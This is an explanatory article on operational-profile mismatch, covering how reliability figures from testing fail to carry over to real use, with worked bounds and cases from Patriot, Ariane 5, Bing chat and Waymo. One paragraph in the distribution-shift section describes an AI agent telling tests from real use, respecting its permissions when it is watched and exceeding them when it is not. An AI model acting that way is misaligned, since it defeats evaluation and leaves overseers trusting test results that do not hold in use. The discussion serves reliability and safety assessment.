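# Operational-profile mismatch: how an AI system's inputs change after it has been tested

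## What a reliability figure measures

Operational-profile mismatch is a difference between the mix of inputs used to test a system and the mix it receives in use. The term comes from software reliability engineering, which estimates how often programs fail. Engineers in that field treat a failure rate as a property of a program together with a pattern of use, so a figure from testing applies in use only to the extent that the two patterns match. AI systems have the same problem. A language model accepts almost any text, its users change their habits after release, and an AI agent, which chooses and carries out steps by itself, partly creates the situations it meets next. A system can fail far more often in use than in testing, without any deception or change in its behavior, because it meets situations that were rare or absent in the tests.

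Suppose a clerk and a notary use the same translation program, which mistranslates 1% of everyday letters and 20% of contracts. The clerk sends nine letters for every contract and gets a faulty translation 2.9% of the time. The notary sends nine contracts for every letter and gets a faulty translation 18.1% of the time. A tester who divided the tests evenly between letters and contracts would report an error rate of 10.5%, which matches neither user's rate.

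### Demands and profiles

A demand is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as a request, a conversation or a trip. The operational profile lists the kinds of demand a system meets in real use, with the probability of each. The idea took shape at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Musa described the profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) as a quantitative characterisation of a system's future use. Its original purpose, according to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect that realism. Slides by Musa (1999) give an example for a telephone product, with a probability of 0.18 for an answered voice call with no pager, 0.17 for an unanswered one and 0.15 for a fax call, among other kinds of demand. The test profile lists the share of tests that the tester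 spends on each kind of demand.

The failure probability per demand, written q, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated profile. If the demands fall into k classes, with pᵢ the share of use that belongs to class i and fᵢ the failure rate within that class, then

q = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

For the clerk this is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same sum to image classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and weight each cell's misclassification rate by the probability that an input falls there. They point out that ordinary test accuracy rests on the assumption that the test set represents the operational profile. That may well be false, since developers normally collect about the same number of examples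 for each category, however often each one occurs in use.

Writing down a profile is harder than the formula makes it look, because the tester needs the probabilities of combinations of inputs, not just of each input separately. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives the example of a hospital program. If 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, a tester who treats the two as independent will run 4.5% of the tests on pregnant men.

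Each fᵢ is also an average over the inputs in its class, so it can change when the mix of those inputs changes. For language models, this effect can be large. Sclar and colleagues reported accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B between prompt formats that did not change the task's meaning. Two users could therefore ask the same questions in the same proportions and still see different failure rates because they format their prompts differently. How often this happens depends on which formats people use, which the experiment did not measure.

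### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a tester draws N demands from the operational profile and the system handles every one correctly. If the true failure probability is q, one demand succeeds with probability 1 − q, and N independent demands all succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. The tester picks a small number α, usually 0.05, and solves

(1 − q)^N = α

Any failure probability q above the solution would have made a clean run less likely than α. The solution is an upper confidence bound at level 1 − α, the highest failure probability compatible with the results at that level. For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so the bound is about −ln(α)/N. With α = 0.05, this is roughly 3/N. Three thousand clean tests therefore support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand demands, at 95% confidence.

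The number of failure-free demands required is inversely proportional to the failure probability being claimed. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6, and *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives matching figures of 4,600 failure-free demands for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than most people would guess. Under what Littlewood and Strigini call quite reasonable assumptions, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

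All of this depends on four assumptions:

- The test profile equals the operational profile. Strigini and Littlewood warn that errors here can in theory put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1, and if the mix changes after the test, the bound needs an extra allowance for the change.
- The tests are independent. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 groups of ten near-copies that pass or fail together, N is really 300 and the bound is 1%, ten times what the tester thinks.
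- The tester has a dependable way to recognise failure, which engineers call an oracle. A checker that misses half of all failures at random doubles the bound, to about 6/N.
- The system stays the same. The British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini report, treats any change to a program as the creation of a new one, which has to demonstrate its reliability from scratch.

Running more tests reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the error caused by violating these assumptions. Testing the system on a million requests drawn from the clerk's correspondence would give a very precise estimate of its reliability for the clerk, but that estimate would be wrong for the notary, whose requests are different.

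### Hunting for faults and estimating reliability

Most testing is done to improve a program rather than to measure its reliability, so developers favour strange, extreme and difficult inputs that are likely to break it. This is sensible, but the number of faults they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet a failure.

The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults he examined would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) notes that most collections of fault reports lack the measure of use needed for this calculation, but IBM had one because it charged customers by machine usage. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works out what the finding implies. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the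 failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

Tests drawn from the operational profile find faults in proportion to the trouble they cause, because the tests will probably trigger any fault that users would trigger often. Strigini and Littlewood relay a report from an AT&T telephone system in which 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. That system's reliability improved markedly faster when testing began with the busiest operations. Strigini and Littlewood do not claim that such testing is always the more efficient way to improve software, and they asked for more data.

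One set of tests can be used both to find faults and to estimate reliability if the tester records how often each kind of demand occurs in testing and in use. Suppose a control program behaves differently in a narrow temperature range that occurs 1% of the time. The tester can run half the tests in that range, where trouble seems likely, and then give its failure rate a weight of 0.01 in the final sum. This correction works only for kinds of demand that the tests include, because the others have no measured failure rate to weight.

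### Benchmarks and the users of a language model

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Zhao argues that a benchmark score and a reliability claim provide different information. The score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, which are often deliberately hard, so most benchmarks are closer to fault-hunting than to reliability testing. A reliability claim must specify how often a stated group of users will meet a stated kind of failure in a fixed version of the service, and with what uncertainty.

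His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, the same model with the same test results would fail on about 41%.

Zhao sketches how a proper reliability claim might look for a customer-support model. A company would accept a given version for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per conversation was below 2.5%. Suppose tests gave an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should withhold acceptance because the bound is above the limit, even though the estimate is below it and the result does not prove that the true rate is too high. The claim must also specify things that a benchmark leaves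 open, such as whether handing the customer to a human counts as a failure. Users may reasonably disagree about that, which is a second reason reliability is specific to its users.

The core of the argument follows from the sum above. If failure rates differ between classes of demand, users with different mixes will generally have different failure probabilities. Strigini and Littlewood already observed in 1997 that operating systems show very different reliabilities from one user to another, and that a profile built for the "average" user may fit nobody. The size of the effect for real users of language models remains an open question. The task mixes in the GPT-4o example are illustrative, not measured, and Zhao presents his wider framework as a research agenda that still needs validation.

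Zhao accepts that benchmark results can support a reliability claim when the benchmark's tasks and their proportions match the intended use, or when someone can justify the link between the two. Rankings can also stay the same across different users. If one model has a lower failure rate than another in every class of demand, and those rates hold for the users concerned, it is more reliable for all of them. When each model does better on some classes, the ranking depends on the user, and the clerk and the notary might rightly choose different products.

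### Changes in inputs, in right answers and in behaviour

Distribution shift is any change, between testing and use, in the probabilities of inputs or in the right answers to them. If a shop's support model gets more questions about refunds in January, the shares pᵢ change, and a tester who knows the failure rate for refund questions can recompute q with the new shares. If the shop shortens its refund period from sixty days to thirty, customers may send the same questions as before, but "sixty days" is now a wrong answer. The failure rate for those questions rises even though the model and the mix of questions are the same. The tester can't detect this by reweighting the old results, because they were marked under the old policy. Someone has to mark the answers again under the new one.

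In both cases the model responds to a given question just as it did in the test. Such a shift is non-strategic, meaning that it makes the test result unreliable even though the AI system neither recognises the test nor tries to mislead the testers. In the strategic case, the system recognises a test and acts differently because of it. For instance, an agent might respect its permissions in an environment that looks artificial and exceed them in one that looks real.

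Which evidence is worth collecting depends on whether the shift is strategic. For non-strategic shift, the useful evidence is about the world: records of what users ask, failure rates for each kind of demand, up-to-date marking, and tests in realistic proportions. If the system recognises tests, even a perfect copy of the users' tasks in the right proportions can mislead when something reveals that it is a test. Splitting every class into demands that look like tests and demands that do not would not solve the problem, because nearly all the testing would fall in the first group and nearly all the use in the second, and weighting cannot supply failure rates for demands that nobody tested. The evidence has to be about the system itself, showing whether it can tell tests from real use, which researchers have begun to measure, and whether it behaves differently when it takes the same task to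 be real.

A gap between test results and results in use does not show whether the shift is strategic. A model may do better on neatly formatted exam questions than on hurried messages simply because it is sensitive to format, as in the LLaMA experiment. That shift is non-strategic, even though the tests look different from the use.

People who game a system are acting strategically. A spammer who learns which phrases a filter blocks will reword the next message, and the filter's failure rate will rise. The shift is still non-strategic on the AI's side, because the filter applies the same rule to every message, whether or not it is part of a test. Such opponents choose their inputs in response to the defences, so, as Zhao notes, the risk they pose need not follow any profile that a tester could sample from in advance. He would address that risk through adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning,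 alongside the reliability estimate for ordinary users.

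## How far a test result carries over to a new mix of inputs

When tests have produced failures, a tester can recompute the failure probability for a new mix of inputs by changing the shares in the weighted sum. If no test fails, every measured failure rate is zero, so the weighted sum is zero for any mix. The tester then has only an upper bound on the failure probability, and that bound holds for the mix used in the tests.

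The nuclear industry faces this problem because its protection systems must shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and nobody knows exactly how often each kind of accident will occur. Engineers tested the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in a thousand. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows what a tester can still claim when the test profile differs from the operational profile.

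### The bound for a changed profile

Suppose the tester runs nᵢ tests in each class i, N tests in all, and sees no failure. If the true failure rates in the k classes are f₁ to fₖ, the chance of that clean run is

(1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − fₖ)^nₖ

The tester discards every combination of failure rates that makes a clean run less likely than α. Many combinations remain, some with all the failures in one class and others with failures spread across classes. Each gives the user a failure probability of q = p₁f₁ + … + pₖfₖ, and the bound is the largest such q.

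A computer can find that maximum for any given set of numbers, but the exact algebra is unwieldy, with up to 2^k − 1 candidate solutions. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each factor (1 − fᵢ)^nᵢ with e^(−nᵢfᵢ), which is never smaller. This keeps every combination that the exact condition would keep and lets in a few more, so the resulting bound can be too high but not too low. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

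n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … + nₖfₖ ≤ ln(1/α)

At 95% confidence, a test with no failures is compatible with any combination of failure rates, across the types of input tested, that would produce about three failures or fewer on average.

Those three failures work like a budget. Raising fᵢ by a small amount δ uses up nᵢδ of the budget and adds pᵢδ to the user's failure probability, so each unit spent in class i adds pᵢ/nᵢ. The worst case for the user spends the whole budget in the class where that ratio is largest, which gives

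q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

A failure rate can't exceed 1, so a single class can account for the whole budget only if it has had at least three tests at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. With fewer tests, the formula still gives a valid bound, but it is higher than necessary.

If the test profile equals the operational profile, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N in every class and the formula reduces to the familiar 3/N. A mismatch multiplies 3/N by S, the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests. S is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one class's share of use must equal or exceed its share of the tests. The bound weakens even when use moves towards well-tested demands. If all use moved into a class that had received half the tests, the bound would double, because the other half of the tests would no longer be relevant to what the user does.

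Bishop and Povyakalo also describe S as reducing the number of relevant tests from N to N/S. With S equal to 2, the 5,000 demands at Sizewell B would count as 2,500, and the 95% bound would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0012, just above the claim. Miller and colleagues suggested in 1992 that testers should discard results that do not fit the new profile, and the derivation supplies the formal justification they did not give.

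### A class with six tests

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, labelled A to E here. At first, the test profile matches the operational profile. The share of the rarest class then rises by ten percentage points, and the share of the most common class falls by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share of use | 95% bound if only this class fails (simple formula) |
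|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| B | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| C | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.051 |
| D | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| E | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

Before the change, every class gives a bound of about 0.001. Afterwards, class C gives a bound of 0.051, because its share of use is 51 times its share of the tests. The 3,000 tests now give the same bound that about 59 tests would have given before the change.

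The exact bound is slightly lower, at 0.040. After six tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%, since a system that succeeds 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of six successes in a row. Multiplying 39% by the new share of 10.2% gives the bound. The simple formula gives a higher bound because it allows a failure rate of 3/6, or 50%.

The system has not changed, and it may never fail in class C. Six tests were enough when class C made up one demand in 500, because even a 39% failure rate there would have caused less than one failure in a thousand demands overall. Six tests are far too few when the class makes up one demand in ten.

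A formula that averages over the classes can give a bound that is too low. Ehrenberger had earlier proposed a bound that sums pᵢ²/nᵢ across the classes. Bishop and Povyakalo show that it falls well below the exact bound in this example, so a tester who used it would claim more than the tests support.

### What extra tests buy

A tester who foresees that a class's share of inputs might rise by Δ can prepare by running N × Δ more tests in that class. Here that means 300 more tests, a 10% increase in the total. Class C then has 306 tests instead of 6, and the bound stays at 0.001 when the class's share rises to 10.2%.

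The extra tests help only if class C's share grows. If class A gained the ten points instead, it would make up 17.8% of inputs but have only 234 tests, and the bound would rise to 0.0023. To keep the bound at 0.001 whichever class gains ten points, the tester has to add 300 tests to each of the five classes. This adds 1,500 tests, half the number in the original run.

Rare classes are the most sensitive to errors in the profile. If engineers expect a demand once in a million and it occurs once in ten thousand, its share is 100 times what they expected. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests per class. For 50 very rare classes, five tests each would add at most 250 to the 4,600 tests needed for a 99% bound of 0.001. These extra tests give only limited protection. Five tests in 4,600 correspond to a share of about 0.1%, so the bound holds only while each of those classes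 stays below roughly one demand in a thousand.

A tester who knows almost nothing about the profile needs many more tests. If any class of input might come to make up all of the use, each class needs as many tests as the whole system would need under a known profile. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001 then takes 3,000 tests without a failure in every class, which is 15,000 tests for five classes and three million for a language model with a thousand kinds of task.

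### Inputs that nobody tested

A class without tests uses none of the budget, however often the system fails in it. Its failure rate can therefore be 1, which adds its whole share of use to the bound. The tester can still use the full budget on the remaining classes. So no bound from testing alone can be lower than the share of use that falls in untested classes.

Suppose a company tests a support model on 3,000 written requests without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. After release, 2% of customers' requests are photographs of receipts, which the tests did not include. The model could fail on all of them, so the bound rises to 2.1%, which is 2% for the photographs plus about 0.1% for the written requests. Even with a million written tests, the bound would still be 2.0%. Adding 60 photograph tests without a failure to the original 3,000 would bring it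 back to 0.1%.

A tester who wants to claim a lower failure probability without running those sixty tests needs some other evidence or assumption. Engineers might have reason to think that the model handles photographs as well as it handles text. A Bayesian tester can also start from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before any testing. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) assigns a failure probability of 1/(nᵢ + 2) to a class with nᵢ clean tests and weights it by the class's share of use. That probability is the average failure rate after the clean tests if every rate was equally plausible at the start. An untested class then has a failure probability of one half, so the photographs contribute 1% instead of 2%. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, and a different prior would give a different figure.

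The result also depends on how the tester divides demands into classes. Almost every prompt a language model receives is new in its exact wording, so a tester who made each wording a separate class would find nearly all use untested and get a bound close to 1. Broader classes avoid this, but only by assuming that the tested prompts represent the others in their class. If the tester counts photographs of receipts as ordinary refund requests, the 2% drops out of the calculation, but the risk stays the same.

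### Reweighting measured failure rates

When the tests have produced failures, the weighted sum with the new shares gives an estimate directly. An equivalent method weights each test result by its class's share of use divided by that class's share of the tests. Statisticians call this importance sampling. As Zhao notes, it gives an unbiased estimate if the sampling assumptions hold. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this kind by Guerriero and colleagues, who choose test cases using signs that a model may misclassify an input.

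Weighting the results requires knowing each class's share of use, and an error in those shares carries over into the estimate. It also requires tests in every class of input that users will submit, and a few tests in a class may not be enough. Suppose 980 of 1,000 tests of the translation program use letters and 20 use contracts, with measured error rates of 1% and 20%. The clerk, who sends mostly letters, gets an estimated error rate of 2.9%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The notary gets an estimate of 18.1%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points because nearly all of that estimate comes from the 20 contracts.

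Reweighting can lower an estimated failure rate as well as raise it, since developers often test software harder than customers use it. *Calibrating Software Reliability Models When the Test Environment Does not Match* (2002) lists aggressive system testing as one reason why test results do not reflect the failure rate that users see. *Adjusting Software Failure Rates that are Estimated from Test Data*, which applies its method to two telecommunications products, reports that test data alone usually overestimate the failure rate in the field.

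That work also gives a method for developers who cannot list the classes and their shares. The method adjusts both the failure rate of each fault and the estimated number of remaining faults, and it uses data from earlier releases to check for a statistically significant difference between test and field conditions. An adjustment based on earlier releases is less reliable the more future use differs from past use. If a new release attracts different users, for example, the old ratio between test failures and field failures may no longer apply.

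### A language model under three mixes

Zhao takes the GPT-4o scores from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, HIP-LLM, combines test results from several task types according to an operational profile. It also uses results on one task type to inform the estimates for related types, and repeats the analysis with a range of priors to produce a band of estimates.

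They tested four models on sets that included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o's 90.9% was its score on BoolQ, and its 55.2% was its score on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H in an imagined user's work. Simple weighted averages of the measured scores show the effect:

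| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The same change in the mix lowers GPT-4o's score by about 29 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 5. The two models score almost the same on BoolQ, so testing on BoolQ alone would not reveal this difference.

The gap grows when a user needs several correct answers in a row. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, this is the probability of success on one task raised to the number of tasks. Over ten tasks, GPT-4o's 87% becomes about 26%, and its 59% becomes about 0.5%. This assumes each task starts in a fresh session. In a long conversation or an agent's workflow, one answer can affect the next, so the calculation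 no longer applies.

GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of the model, scored 82.0%, but in the paper's discussion of its plots, GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4o-mini on that set. If GPT-4o's true score were close to 85%, the mix would hardly matter for it either. The example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

### Studies of errors in the profile

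A change from 10% to 90% is drastic, and a developer who has studied the users will usually make smaller errors in predicting the mix of inputs. Researchers have studied how much these smaller errors matter since at least Musa (1994), *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*. Much of this work concerns reliability-growth models, which forecast a program's failure rate from the failures observed while developers test it and fix its faults.

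The results are mixed. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random flow graphs to stand in for programs, introduced errors into the operational profile, and computed reliability estimates with four growth models. The errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the errors in the profile, so a tester cannot assume that doubling the profile error only doubles the estimate error. They concluded that the field needed more robust models.

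Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a software system whose faults they already knew, so they could measure its actual reliability growth and compare it with the models' estimates under several profiles. Errors in the profile did not affect the estimates heavily, and their effect depended strongly on how accurately the system had been tested. The result is more persuasive than one from random graphs because the system was real and its faults were known, but it comes from only one system.

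Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found in a simulation that estimates were similarly robust to errors in the profile. The simulated system had four classes of task and a known success probability of 0.586, which they estimated with four statistical methods, using class shares with random errors of up to 20% of their true value. With 1,900 tests, the estimates were off by 0.009 to 0.016, compared with 0.004 to 0.012 with the true shares. With 19,000 tests, three of the four methods came closer to the truth with the wrong shares than with the right ones. This can only be luck, so the error in the profile mattered no more than the noise in the samples.

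*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) reports a much wider range of results. It starts from a bound on the probability that a single fault causes a failure after testing. A fault that causes a failure with probability λ per run has a probability of λ(1 − λ)^T of causing no failure in T tests and then causing one on the next run. This probability is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, because a fault that often causes failures is likely to show up in testing, and one that rarely does is unlikely to cause a failure on the next run. A program with F faults therefore has a failure probability below F/(eT), as long as the operational profile stays the same.

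For each segment of the program's code, Bishop divides how often it runs under the new profile by how often it ran in testing. He then averages these ratios over the program, giving longer segments more weight. The method assumes that each fault is in one segment, causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs, and is equally likely to be in any line.

He tried the method on a reactor-shutdown program with 12 known faults, using 10,000 runs for each of three input patterns: evenly spread values, mostly central values and mostly extreme values. After testing with evenly spread values, switching to extreme values multiplied the bound by 1.21, and switching to central values multiplied it by 0.90. After testing with central values, switching to extreme values multiplied it by 346. The central values had never reached six of the program's 140 executable segments and had rarely reached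 some others. In a second program, from the European Space Agency, switching between two profiles multiplied the bound by 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other.

The effect of switching between the same two profiles can thus be small or large, depending on which one the tester used. Bishop suggests extra tests for the least-used code, but he does not recommend abandoning realistic tests, because nobody had checked his assumptions on realistic programs. The method is hard to apply to a language model. A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so counting executed segments would reveal little about which abilities the tests had exercised.

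### Why the typical error can be small and the worst case large

Suppose the shares change from pᵢ to p′ᵢ while the failure rates within the classes stay the same. The failure probability then changes by

q′ − q = (p′₁ − p₁)f₁ + … + (p′ₖ − pₖ)fₖ

Let d be the share of use that moves from one class to another. This is the total variation distance between the two profiles, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of classes. Each demand that moves changes its chance of failure by at most the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. The size of the total change is therefore at most

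d × (highest fᵢ − lowest fᵢ)

The change is usually smaller than this limit. Random errors in the shares move some use towards classes with high failure rates and some towards classes with low ones, so their effects partly cancel, as in the simulation with 20% errors. Careful testing and repair can also bring the failure rates in all classes close to zero, leaving little difference between them. That is one plausible reason why Pasquini and colleagues found that the influence of profile errors depended on the testing.

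The limit matters when all the use that shifts goes into one class whose failure rate is high or unknown. In the five-class example, d is 0.1, so if class C had no tests, its failure rate could be 1 and the overall failure probability could rise by about 0.1. The six tests without a failure reduce the bound to 0.040, and 300 more reduce it to 0.001.

An average over the possible failure rates changes less than the bound does. When class C grows, the estimate for the five classes from the Bayesian formula 1/(nᵢ + 2) rises roughly ninefold, from about 0.0016 to about 0.014, while the exact bound rises fortyfold. The average may be good enough for choosing between two products. A regulator deciding whether a reactor may run has more reason to use the bound, because the average would not show that class C might fail often.

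How much an error matters also depends on the failure probability the tester wants to claim. An error of 0.01 made little practical difference in the simulation, where the true failure probability was 0.414. For a protection system with a claimed failure probability of 0.001, the same error would mean eleven times as many failures as claimed. Evidence that estimates are robust for software that fails often therefore does not carry over to claims about rare failures.

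The simulation also changed every share randomly and by a limited amount, whereas real changes are often concentrated in a few shares. When a company adds a feature, users start making more of the demands that had few tests because hardly anyone could make them before.

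## New users, tasks and conditions after release

A system's operational profile can change for reasons other than people adapting their habits to it. A company may win new customers, engineers may put old software into a new machine, or operators may leave equipment running longer than its designers expected. Fleets grow, and sometimes the power fails. These changes do the most damage when they lead to the system being used in untested conditions, because the earlier test results then put no limit on the failure rate.

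### A missile battery that ran for a hundred hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to a small timing error that grew for as long as the system stayed on.

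Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected each battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, and the batteries generally stayed in one place.

After the radar detects a missile, Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion lost a fraction of a second that grew in proportion to the count, so the range gate shifted away from the missile by a distance proportional to both the missile's speed and the time since the system was last switched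 on.

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the range gate had shifted so far that the missile lay outside it and the system could no longer track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its range gate had shifted about five times as far.

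The Scuds' higher speed was harmless by itself. After four hours of running, the shift would have been about 27 metres, so a morning-long test with realistic targets would have found nothing wrong. Even a thousand successful interceptions in the first eight hours would have been no evidence of how the system would perform in the hundredth hour. A tester who classifies demands by type of target but not by running time gives early and late demands the same failure rate.

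### Old software on a new rocket

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, ran practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

One part of the software aligned the system's sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The alignment routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up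 horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

The software responded to the error by shutting its computer down. A back-up unit, running in parallel with the same software and flight data, had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic output from the failed primary unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Back-up units protect a rocket against random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units at once, but a change in the inputs affects both units together.

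The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would impose. But nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the full flight, a software model replaced the real units. The Board accepted that the engineers had technically valid reasons for using the model, including doubts about the precision of the test signals, but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation.

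In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency conceded that the tests were not representative enough and promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectories, so no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the fault.

### Long conversations

A language model's answer depends on the conversation so far as well as on the latest message. The fiftieth message in a conversation therefore gives the model a very different input from an opening question, even if both are worded the same. A benchmark of single questions tests only the start of conversations.

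Microsoft met this problem in February 2023, when it gave a limited group of users a chat version of its search engine, Bing. These users were in more than 169 countries, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week. Some had sessions of 15 or more questions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023), and some chats lasted over two hours. People also used Bing for new tasks. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using a search tool for "social entertainment", according to the news site OnMSFT. In long sessions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers.

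Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Starting a new session removes the old conversation, much as restarting a Patriot battery reset its clock to zero.

Microsoft also reported that only about 1% of chats had fifty or more messages. How rare long chats are in testing depends on whether a demand is defined as a message or a conversation. Suppose the other 99% of chats averaged five messages. Long chats would then contain at least 9% of all messages, so sampling by message would select them about nine times as often as sampling by conversation. The tester needs to choose the unit that matches the claim. For example, a claim about how many users will see a serious failure requires sampling whole conversations.

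The problem persisted in later chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, it said, the model may correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. A test that covered only the first reply would miss this failure.

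OpenAI has since changed its models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the company's claim that an updated version of GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, which still allows up to one failure in twenty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further updates meant to help the model recognise a risk that emerges gradually.

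Task length also matters for models that work without a user. In 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for very long autonomous work had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

### Hundreds of cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that is uncertain at a dark signal may request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

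Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable difficulty in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above the normal number and arrived faster than the staff could answer them. The delays left some cars stationary at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

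A simple queue shows why the trouble began so abruptly. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At fifteen, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait fifteen minutes. Any service with a fixed number of staff has a similar threshold.

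The failure rate at a dark traffic signal depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. A tester could send one car through a dark signal a thousand times without seeing a delay, but the result would hold only while the staff who answer those requests had time to spare. Reweighting the test results to reflect a larger share of dark signals would not correct for this.

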